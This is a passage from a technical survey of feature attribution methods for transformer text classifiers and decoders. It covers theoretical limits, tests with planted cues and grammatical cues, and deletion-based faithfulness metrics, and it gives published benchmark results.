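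An attribution score is often read as the amount by which the output would fall if the word were removed. This reading would be exactly right for an additive model, which gives each word a fixed weight and sums the weights. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers without position information can't represent such a model, except in trivial cases.

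The proof uses repeated words. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, an additive model outputs 1.5 when the word occurs once, 3 when it occurs twice and 4.5 when it occurs three times. In a transformer, attention weights add up to 1, so attending to several copies of the same vector gives that vector again. The output therefore stays the same however often the word is repeated and however many layers the model has.

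Real transformers do encode positions, so they could in principle count the repetitions. Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts that used a vocabulary of ten words and were labelled by an additive rule. When they tested the models on repetitions of "perfect", the outputs barely changed with the length of the text. Small fully connected networks learned the rule much better.

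One proposal gives each word two scores, a value v and an importance s, and approximates the model's output by an average of the values, weighted by a softmax over the importances. Suppose "perfect" has v = 2 and s = 1.1, while "the" has v = 0.5 and s = 0. The weights are about 0.75 and 0.25, so "the perfect" gets 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 1.63. On its own, "the" counts slightly for the label, but removing it from "the perfect" raises the output to 2, so no single score for "the" could describe both effects.

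When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real texts, this model predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less error than the next best method. Single scores might still be good enough for a particular text, since the proof only rules out an additive model that is exact for all texts. But the proof is a reason to check how well those scores predict the effect of removing several words.

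### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining one concrete question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For models A and B, the question was whether raising x raises the output. Running each model at x = 1 and x = 1.1 answers it for that increase.

In text, if the question is whether deleting "wonderful" would change the label, the single extra forward pass of leave-one-out is enough.

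Questions about many possible changes to a text require sampling. For example, a developer might ask how often a prediction stays the same when random synonyms replace a fifth of the words. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 random samples give an estimate within 5 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. Getting within 1 point at the same confidence requires about 18,400 samples.

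This takes a lot of computation compared with a gradient, and a different question may require new queries. The developer also has to decide how to choose the replacements, and the answer applies only to replacements chosen that way. But more computation makes the answer more accurate, whereas computing Integrated Gradients or Shapley values more precisely wouldn't help to distinguish f from g.

### Attribution as linear approximation

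Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an explanation of why methods disagree. They show that eight popular methods all approximate the model by a linear function, whose coefficients are the attribution scores. The methods differ in the inputs on which the approximation should be good and in what it has to match. With a zero baseline, seven of them are:

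| Method | Inputs considered | What the linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Points extremely close to the input | Derivatives |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Derivatives |
| Input×Gradient | The input scaled by factors just below 1 | Derivatives |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Derivatives |
| Leave-one-out | Changes to one feature at a time | Outputs |
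| LIME | Random deletions, mostly of few features | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random deletions, mostly of very few or nearly all features | Outputs |

The eighth method, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that adds continuous noise. DeepLIFT doesn't fit the scheme, and Han and colleagues didn't analyse any vector-based methods.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the model isn't linear, an explanation that is accurate for one set of inputs will be inaccurate for some other set, and its largest error there is at least the smallest worst-case error any linear function could achieve.

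The two-word classifier f shows the trade-off. Its gradient at (1, 1) corresponds to the constant function 1, which is exact wherever x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 but wrong by 1 on the empty text. The Shapley values correspond to 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is exact for the full text and the empty text but wrong by 0.5 when only one word is present. Neither set of scores is a mistake, but scores that are accurate in one region can mislead a user who wants to know about another.

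The way a test alters features can also determine which attribution methods do best. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from national statistics, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should change the output very little if the ranking is right. When they set these features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

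Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model were as simple as the explanation. For features that are either present or absent, LIME, Kernel SHAP and leave-one-out can do this. For features with several discrete values, none of the eight methods is guaranteed to do so. This favours perturbation-based methods for questions about deleting words, but none of the eight is suitable for questions about replacing them.

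### Attention flow and Shapley values

Vector-based methods generally lack such guarantees, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) tried to provide one for attention flow in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. A Shapley value divides a payoff among players, and the payoff need not be the model's output. They take the tokens of one layer as the players and the total flow through the attention graph as the payoff. No flow passes between tokens in the same layer, so blocking one removes its own flow and leaves the others' unchanged. Each token therefore adds the same amount to every group it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value.

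"Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations" argues that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values. The payoff for a group of tokens would have to be the total attention that its members give. Each token's weights add up to 1, so adding a token to a group always raises the payoff by 1. Every attending token would then have a Shapley value of 1, which contradicts the fact that some receive more attention than others. The paper extends the argument to attention rollout and also proves that leave-one-out scores aren't Shapley values outside special cases.

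The Shapley value proof does little to distinguish attention flow from attention weights, because any list of scores can be the Shapley values of some game. Suppose three words have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the payoff of each group is the sum of its members' weights. Each word always adds its own weight, so the weights are the Shapley values. The proof for attention flow uses a payoff of this kind, since the flow is computed once and not recomputed when a token is missing. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) uses a similar payoff and acknowledges that the correspondence is trivial.

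The original proof also has a gap. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, point out that a graph can have several maximum flows. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to the same position, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. One token could supply all of it, or each could supply half, so their scores aren't well defined. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that makes the solution unique and would split the flow equally here. Computing each token's maximum flow separately, as *Attention Flows for General Transformers* does, also gives unique scores (0.5 each in this example).

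Even when the scores are unique, the guarantee applies to the flow through the attention graph, not to how much a word contributed to the probability of "positive", because the payoff leaves out the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the classifier. In some versions, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht bring in the label by using gradients of the attention weights, but the payoff is still a flow.

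### Rankings that change with retraining

A user may also want the scores to stay the same when someone retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that if features are strongly correlated, no method can simultaneously rank every pair of them, reflect each model faithfully, and give the same ranking after retraining.

For example, suppose "wonderful" and "superb" nearly always occur together in the training reviews. One training run might produce a classifier that relies mostly on "wonderful", while a run with another random seed might produce one that relies mostly on "superb". A ranking that is faithful to each classifier has to put a different word first in each case, so it can't be stable across runs. A method can avoid this conflict only by ranking the two words as tied.

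Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models, which gives interchangeable features roughly equal scores. The average helps show which words are informative in a dataset, but it may not describe any one of the models. Someone checking a particular classifier before releasing it needs the scores for that classifier, even if training with another seed would change them.

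## Tests on models with a planted cue

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. In the film review where the gradient norm ranked "eastwood" first, Input×Gradient and LIME ranked it last, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling score.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, measured how common such conflicts are. They trained an LSTM (a recurrent network) and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) as classifiers, then used Kendall's τ to compare how several methods ranked the words. On full film reviews, the average τ between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.65 for the LSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT. Between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, it was 0.73 for the LSTM and 0.14 for DistilBERT. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate the same Shapley values, but the τ between them was only 0.11 on DistilBERT, so at least one of them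 probably gives poor estimates for that model.

A low τ can exaggerate the disagreement between methods, because τ also counts the order of unimportant words. Suppose two methods rank the same two words of a 20-word sentence first and second but put the other 18 in unrelated orders. Only 37 of the 190 pairs of words are sure to be in the same order, and τ is about 0.19 on average. For a 200-word review it would be about 0.02. Neely and colleagues show a sentence where nearly all the methods highlight "technically" although their average τ is 0.01. Unimportant words can't fully explain the low values, since τ was high for the LSTM on the same kind of review. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) instead measures agreement on the k highest-ranked words, which is closer to what a user looks at.

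*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5 even between methods that people treat as interchangeable. It argues that such disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline and a way of altering the input. The plain gradient and Kernel SHAP, for example, compute different quantities, so there is little reason to expect them to agree.

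Comparing attribution methods with each other can't show which one is right. To test that, researchers need to know in advance what a model's predictions depend on, and one way to arrange this is to plant a cue in its training data.

### How the test works

Bastings and colleagues added new tokens, such as #0 and #1, to a classifier's vocabulary, so that the tokens had no meaning from ordinary text. They then made these tokens decide the label in one of three ways:

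- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a further special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** #0 followed later by #1 means label 0, and the reverse order means label 1.

The two-token cues imitate patterns like "3 out of 10", which film review classifiers are known to learn. The "3" alone indicates little about the review, and the order of the tokens matters.

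Each added training example was a text from the original dataset with the cue inserted at random positions and the label set to match the cue, whatever the text said. These examples made the training set 20% larger. A test set was also made in which every text contained a cue, and a second model was trained on the original data only.

If the first model uses the cue, it should be right on almost 100% of the cue test set, and the second model should be right on only 50%, which is chance. Both conditions held. Every model trained with cues reached at least 99.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 percentage points or less on average. The second model's 50% rules out other words in the test texts giving away the label.

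The checks are weaker for two-token cues. Every text in the cue test set contains the complete cue, so a model that used #0 or #1 but ignored the context token would also get 100%. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by putting single cue tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels. But the two accuracy figures don't show whether this worked, so a method that finds only one of the two tokens might sometimes be faithful to the model.

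They scored each method on precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of the top k tokens that belong to the cue, where k is the number of tokens in the cue. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find the whole cue. For example, if a cue's two tokens rank 1st and 13th, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 13.

### Results for BERT and the LSTM

On short sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), the precision was:

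| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
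| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The Integrated Gradients figures are for 1,000 steps, with the mask token as the baseline for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 masks.

The L2 norm, one of the simplest methods, performed best on BERT. Its precision was at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and cue, and its lowest was 0.87, for the token-in-context cue in full-length film reviews. In those reviews its mean rank was 2, the best possible, compared with 97 for LIME, 109 for Integrated Gradients and 214 for Input×Gradient. A developer reading down any of those last three rankings would usually give up before finding both tokens.

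On the LSTM, the L2 norm typically found only one of the two tokens. Input×Gradient always found the single token on this model, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context cue in full-length reviews, a weakness that a single-token test would not have revealed.

The configuration of a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Replacing the norm with the mean lowered the precision of the gradient method on BERT from about 1 to about 0.4. With a baseline of zero vectors, Integrated Gradients had exactly the same precision on BERT as Input×Gradient in all nine cases, so its extra passes did not improve precision. Its precision was usually much higher with the mask token as the baseline. With the padding token, it was higher still for the single token in short sentences (0.79) but only 0.14 for the ordered pair. For the single token in a dataset of toxic comments, explaining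 the probability instead of the logit lowered the precision of Integrated Gradients with the mask token from about 0.7 to 0.28.

Details such as whether the derivatives are averaged can lead to wrong conclusions about the methods themselves. Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for another team's poor result on SST-2, where the team found a single planted token only 12–13% of the time.

They suggest that the gradient norm works well on BERT because its residual connections make the gradients less noisy than the LSTM's, but they didn't test this explanation. The planted tokens may also have helped. These tokens occurred only in examples made for the experiment, so training could make BERT's output unusually sensitive to them.

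Bastings and colleagues published these results in 2022. They used an LSTM with about 5 million parameters and a BERT with 109 million. They trained only one model for each combination, so the figures don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Large scores with the wrong sign

The rankings run from the most positive score to the most negative, so a signed method has to give the cue a large score with the right sign. A norm is never negative, so it only has to be large for the cue.

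This probably explains much of Input×Gradient's failure on BERT. It ranked the single token first in 29% of the SST-2 sentences, yet the token's mean rank was 17. In the other 71%, its average rank must have been about

(17 − 0.29 × 1) / 0.71 ≈ 23.5

SST-2 sentences average about 20 tokens, or a few more once BERT has split rare words into pieces, so when the cue wasn't ranked first, it was usually at or near the bottom. The same calculation for full-length reviews, which are about ten times as long, gives a rank of 257. A method that didn't detect the cue would rank it somewhere in the middle. Input×Gradient seems to have detected the cue and often given it a large negative score, as if it were evidence against the label it actually determined.

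Sorting by absolute value might therefore have found the cue much more often, but the sign would still be unreliable, and the norm has no sign. A developer who wants to know whether "eastwood" pushes a review towards "positive" or "negative" would do better with LIME, which matched or beat the other signed methods in the table for all nine combinations on BERT.

### Grammatical cues

Tests can also take known answers from grammar, which does not require retraining the model. In the earlier example about the pictures of Martha, a model that chooses "do" over "does" should rely on "pictures". Researchers have used such sentences to test vector-based methods, which Bastings and colleagues left out.

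*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* examined each layer of BERT separately. Raw attention weights assigned the cue word less importance than random scores did. Multiplying the weights by vector lengths helped considerably, but including the residual connection and the first normalisation step made the cue seem almost unused. Value Zeroing showed that the cue was used in every layer.

The paper then trained a small classifier on each layer's vector at the masked word to predict whether the cue was singular or plural. The classifier tended to do better at layers where Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight (a rank correlation of 0.65). The correlation for Input×Gradient was −0.96. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT has only 12 layers and the classifier kept improving with depth, so any score that rises through the layers would correlate with it. It also doesn't count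 against Input×Gradient in its usual form, which takes derivatives with respect to the input rather than a middle layer.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues' *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) tested how well ALTI-Logit finds the cue that makes a decoder prefer one word to another, such as "has" to "have". The measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the first cue token, so it is 1 if the cue always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On GPT-2 Small, for sentences with a distracting noun like "Martha", ALTI-Logit scored 0.95, the gradient norm 0.62, leave-one-out 0.56 and Input×Gradient 0.36. Random scores got 0.49.

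ALTI-Logit wasn't always best. When "even" at the start of a sentence ruled out a later "ever", the gradient norm scored 0.79 and ALTI-Logit only 0.42, below the random baseline of 0.60. For a noun that had to agree with the word just before it ("this" or "these"), a simpler version that didn't trace contributions through the lower layers scored 0.74, against 0.65 for ALTI-Logit. Tracing these contributions helped most when the cue was far from the predicted word.

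One of the datasets also had some cues mislabeled. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that Ferrando and colleagues had marked the first subject in each sentence as the cue, even when it belonged to a different verb. With the correct subject marked, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 Small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

The corrected dataset has 29,000 natural sentences. This is how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

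| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The gradient norm did as well as any other method on BERT, which fits the planted-cue results, but it was barely better than chance on Llama. Results were similar for larger versions of GPT-2 and Llama. The advice to use the gradient norm on BERT therefore shouldn't be applied to recent decoders. The residual-connection explanation also looks incomplete, because GPT-2 and Llama have residual connections too. *A Close Look* doesn't explain why the results differ between model families.

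*A Close Look* also tried a measure of sign, which counts a token as correct if it is in the subject and has a positive score, or is outside the subject and has a zero or negative score. Random scores got 0.50, and AttnLRP got between 0.38 and 0.41 on the three models. The gradient norm got 0.04 on BERT because it is never negative and the subject makes up about 4% of the tokens. The paper concludes that the measure rests on a bad assumption, since words outside the subject needn't count against the right verb.

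In grammar tests, the rule determines which words the model should use, but the model may rely on others. Planted cues mostly avoid this problem. For example, a sentence beginning "Many people" marks the plural twice, and a model could rely on either word. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences for this reason. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* uses Value Zeroing to find out which cues a model relies on in texts with several, but this assumes the method is accurate.

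*GECOBench* (2024) raises a similar problem. It alters the gender of certain words in its sentences, and only those words predict the label in the new dataset. But a pretrained model may have learned to associate other words with men or women, and a method that highlights those words would lose points for reporting a real bias in the model.

### Rare cues in a decoder

The planted tokens in Bastings and colleagues' experiment never occur in normal text, and about one in six training examples contained a cue. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names as a more realistic cue. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after placing one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When reviews with a planted name made up 0.3% of the training set, putting the "negative" name into positive test reviews lowered accuracy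 from 84% to 54%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the misleading name. Even a name that occurred in 0.1% of the reviews, and had the usual label in only 80% of those, lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

They traced the effect to a few attention heads in the later layers and used this to build a vector-based method, Head-based Token Attribution. It selects the heads that most affect the difference between the logits for "positive" and "negative". For each token, it multiplies each selected head's attention weight by the amount the token's transformed vector would add to this difference, then sums the results over those heads. Switching off such heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that they produced most of the effect.

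Eshuijs and colleagues then put either the "negative" name or a neutral one into 1,000 positive reviews, and checked how well each method's scores separated the two names. Their method and LIME both did better than Integrated Gradients. They were about equal at scoring the "negative" name higher than the neutral one, but Eshuijs and colleagues' method left a wider gap between the two names' scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It also needs only one forward pass, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

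This is easier than finding the cue among all the words of a review, because the researchers already knew where the name was. They also took the absolute values of the scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether any method connected the name with the right label. Their method assigns scores to positions in the text, so if the model gathers the sentiment of a whole sentence at its full stop, the full stop could get the highest score.

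*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tests attribution methods without planting a cue. It edits the tokens that a method highlights in the input to the decoder Gemma-2b, keeping the text fluent, and checks whether the predicted next word changes. This avoids retraining the model, but leaves no known answer to check the attributions against.

### Evidence spread over many words

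Planted cues are a good model of one practical task, finding out whether a classifier depends on a word or short phrase it should ignore. A method that can't find #0 in a 20-word sentence is unlikely to reveal that a classifier relies on an actor's name. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) argues that such explicit cues are unrealistically easy to detect, and sorts subtler ones into seven types. Its experiments test whether models resist the subtler cues, but not whether attribution methods find them.

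Most reviews have no single decisive word. Suppose ten mildly positive words each add 0.3 to the logit. A method that gave one of them a score of 3 and the others 0 would badly misdescribe the prediction, but singling out one word in the same way would produce a perfect result on a single-token cue. Precision and mean rank also ignore how the scores are distributed below the cue, so they don't measure how well a method divides credit among many words.

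Jantsch and colleagues found this difference with Llama-3.1-8B. Several methods were competitive with theirs on factual questions and reading comprehension, where one short span usually contains the answer. They designed their method to accumulate evidence scattered over many tokens, as in film reviews. Planted-cue tests of the kind described here would not show whether it succeeds.

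## Tests that delete words from the input

Deletion tests remove the highest-scoring words and measure how much the output changes. They do not require a planted cue or a grammar rule, so researchers can run them on any trained model and any text, including reviews where the evidence is spread across many words.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without the highest-scoring words the probability is 0.40, and with only those words it is 0.85. The two standard measures are

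comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words) = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top words only) = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count as signs that the scores are faithful. Sufficiency can be negative. In a film review quoted in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, the words "the greatest family-oriented" get a higher probability of being positive on their own than the whole sentence does. Some papers reverse the scale so that higher sufficiency is better, which makes it easy to misread a table.

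The same word can get the best possible score on one measure and the worst on the other. In the classifier that needs only one of "wonderful" and "superb", keeping either word alone preserves the output, so its sufficiency is 0, the best value. Removing that word also changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is 0, the worst value. In the classifier that needs both "not" and "bad", removing either word changes the output, and so does keeping only that word. Each word therefore scores 1 on both measures, which is the best value for comprehensiveness and the worst for sufficiency.

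Both measures depend on how many words count as "top". A deletion curve avoids this choice by recording the probability as words are removed one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. Suppose the probability for a four-word text starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The area under this curve is about 0.36. If another method's order gives 0.85, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the area is about 0.63, so the first method ranked the important words higher. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the words back in the same order.

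Normalised versions adjust for how much the output can change. If the classifier above gives an empty text a probability of 0.30, the largest expected fall is 0.60. Normalised comprehensiveness is then 0.50 / 0.60 ≈ 0.83, and normalised sufficiency, on the reversed scale, is 1 − 0.05 / 0.60 ≈ 0.92. Without this step, every method would look bad on a text that the classifier would still call positive with all its words deleted.

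### Published scores

Ferreira and colleagues used normalised scores to compare six techniques on film-review sentences, with a classifier built on BigBird-RoBERTa, an encoder for long texts. They kept or removed between 1% and 100% of the tokens. ALTI and both versions of DecompX did better than top-layer attention, attention rollout and Input×Gradient. They note that this matches the results in the papers that introduced ALTI and DecompX. The agreement is useful because a method's inventors usually choose the test, the models and the competitors, whereas Ferreira and colleagues were comparing other people's methods. But they included only one gradient-based method and no perturbation-based ones.

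For decoders, Jantsch and colleagues tested their own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), on Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the embeddings of the top tokens with zero vectors and measured the probability of the correct next token ("disruption", where lower is better). Then they zeroed all the other tokens instead ("recovery", where higher is better). The table gives recovery minus disruption, each averaged over different numbers of tokens:

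| Method | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Input×Gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
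| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP's lead is largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. On the other two tasks, attention weights were slightly better than LTP at finding tokens whose removal lowers the probability (for factual statements, their disruption score was 5.3 against LTP's 5.8, and lower is better). LTP did better overall on those tasks because its top tokens preserved the prediction better. Jantsch and colleagues found the same ordering on five other models. But they chose the test, and they did not include perturbation-based methods or AttnLRP, the source of LTP's treatment of the softmax.

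Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, compared all three families on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They removed or added 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the predicted label flipped. More flips are better for deletion, and fewer are better for insertion. These are the areas under the curves for Llama on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage:

| Method | Reviews: deletion (higher is better) | Reviews: insertion (lower is better) | BoolQ: deletion (higher is better) | BoolQ: insertion (lower is better) |
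|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.168 | 0.136 | 0.296 | 0.100 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.193 | 0.129 | 0.296 | 0.101 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.169 | 0.128 | 0.285 | 0.114 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.124 | 0.296 | 0.099 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.189 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.215 | 0.134 | 0.267 | 0.174 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.083 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| ReAGent | 0.182 | 0.171 | 0.230 | 0.211 |
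| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.229 | 0.209 |

Attention and Value Zeroing did best on reviews, while the gradient-based methods did best on BoolQ. The same reversal appeared on Mistral. So which family works best depends on the task, even with the same model and test. ReAGent was hardly better than random scores, although its inventors found it the most faithful method in more than half of their comparisons.

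The two studies also disagree about the plain gradient. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about a passage, but the plain gradient did worse than random scores in one study and was among the best methods in the other. The type of answer may partly explain this, since BoolQ answers are "true" or "false", while the model can copy the answers to Jantsch and colleagues' questions from the passage. The studies also use different measures, and a probability can fall a long way without the label changing.

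Grad-ELLM did better on the Llama reviews when Huang and Chan replaced the method's rescaled similarities with the model's attention weights (0.252 against 0.215 for deletion). They explain that rescaling gives many tokens similar scores, so small errors can swap their order, and a deletion curve depends only on that order.

### Why the scores are hard to interpret

In deletion tests, as in perturbation-based methods, the probability may fall because the text has become unnatural rather than because information is missing. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compared removing the words outside the rationale with masking them, on two encoders and two small decoders, and found similar sufficiency scores. The choice between removal and masking is therefore less of a concern, but both leave fragments that nobody would write, so the comparison can't show how natural text would have scored.

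Deletion tests also favour methods that resemble them. If a test deletes a single word, no method can score higher than leave-one-out, which by definition ranks first the word whose removal lowers the probability most. This advantage shrinks as the test removes more words, because leave-one-out doesn't measure how words act together. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that setting features to zero favoured one group of methods, while adding noise favoured another.

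Huang and Chan raise the same concern about Value Zeroing. They argue that it should in theory do best on tests that measure changes in probability, because the method itself zeroes tokens and measures the effect. They expect counting label flips to weaken this advantage. The claim that Value Zeroing should do best seems too strong, because its original form measures how far a layer's vectors move, not how much the final probability changes. It also did worse than the gradient-based methods on BoolQ.

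Another problem with sufficiency is that models can be more accurate on texts with high values. If a value near zero means that the words people marked are informative, models should tend to be right on texts with low values. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compared the tenth of texts with the highest values with the tenth with the lowest. For a BERT model trained with the marked words, on a task of recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics, accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the texts with high values. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo on a grammatical task, but 9 points for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT, a more recent encoder.

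The paper concludes that sufficiency partly measures how the remaining context affects the prediction. A high value can mean that the context adds useful evidence, and a low value can mean that it interferes with the marked words. In the example of "the greatest family-oriented", the other words lowered the probability, which improved the sufficiency of the marked words without making them more informative.

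Some of the 62-point gap may come from the measure itself, though, because the paper uses the probability of the correct label. If the model mislabels the full text, this probability is already low and can't fall much further, so the texts with the largest falls will mostly be ones the model got right. The general conclusion doesn't depend on the gap, because the formula subtracts one probability from another and the context affects only the first.

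For the same marked words, sufficiency was also positive overall for BERT but negative overall for ModernBERT, so a score of 0.05 doesn't mean the same thing for every model. Sufficiency also depends on how many words are kept. On a hate-speech dataset with several annotators, the words that any annotator had marked were more sufficient than the words that all of them had marked, for all four models. The paper suggests that the words only some annotators marked are informative, but a longer selection also leaves out less of the text. A fair comparison of attribution methods should therefore use one model and keep the same number of words for each method.

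### Retraining, realistic replacements and soft masking

One remedy for unnatural texts is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). As Huang and Chan describe it, ROAR deletes the top words from the training texts, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy drops. The new model has seen texts with gaps, so the gaps alone should no longer confuse it.

But the retrained classifier is a different model from the one being explained. If the original relies on "wonderful" and a method correctly identifies this word, the retrained classifier can learn to use "superb" instead, and its accuracy may not drop at all. Li and colleagues' experiment with word vectors had this outcome. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding which words are informative in a dataset than to checking an explanation of a particular model. It also needs a new training run for every method and every number of deleted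 words.

Another remedy is to replace the missing words with plausible ones. Shilpika and colleagues propose a score for prompt tokens that averages over all possible values of a token. This is in effect a comprehensiveness score of this kind on a logarithmic scale. As a test for single tokens, it would rank their own method first, because the method uses the same score. It is also difficult to extend to several tokens, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two missing tokens have 10 billion possible pairs of values, too many to average over exactly.

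Soft masking, which Zhao and Shan used to test ReAGent, doesn't delete a fixed number of top words. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1. A token with a score of 0.9 stays in about nine out of ten sampled texts, and one with a score of 0.1 stays in about one out of ten. The test then compares the model's whole probability distribution over the next token with the original one, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. If D is this distance for a sampled text and D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

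soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft comprehensiveness removes each token with a probability equal to its score, then computes D / D₀. Higher values are better for both soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency. With D₀ = 0.8, a text that keeps the important tokens and has D = 0.2 gets a soft sufficiency of 0.75.

Soft masking uses the sizes of the scores, not only their order. Zhao and Shan also hoped it would avoid unnatural inputs, but it is hard to see why it would. It chooses the missing tokens at random, but still replaces each one with a zero vector, as ordinary deletion does.

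### Keeping the same number of words

Huang and Chan found a more basic flaw. The expected number of tokens that soft masking keeps is the sum of the attribution scores, so a method whose scores are larger on average keeps more of the text and gets a better sufficiency score for it. On film reviews with Llama, the expected numbers of words kept and the soft sufficiency scores were:

| Method | Words kept | Soft sufficiency |
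|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Input×Gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores carry no information about the text, yet they beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which also kept far more words than the others. The bias is less visible in comprehensiveness, where random scores got 0.005, about the same as the gradient-based methods.

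Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average becomes a target π. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.25. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.4. The order stays the same, and with π = 0.4 every method keeps 40% of the tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, draw three random texts for each value, and report the area under the resulting curve.

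The correction can't work for every set of scores, because a score of 0 stays at 0 when raised to any positive power. If a method gives half the tokens a score of 0, no positive power will make the average exceed 0.5. Equal numbers of words also don't guarantee equal amounts of information, but the comparison is fairer than without the correction.

The next table gives the corrected sufficiency scores, averaged over three classification datasets and two datasets of generated text. In the last two columns, the model reuses the attention weights from the original text when it processes the masked one:

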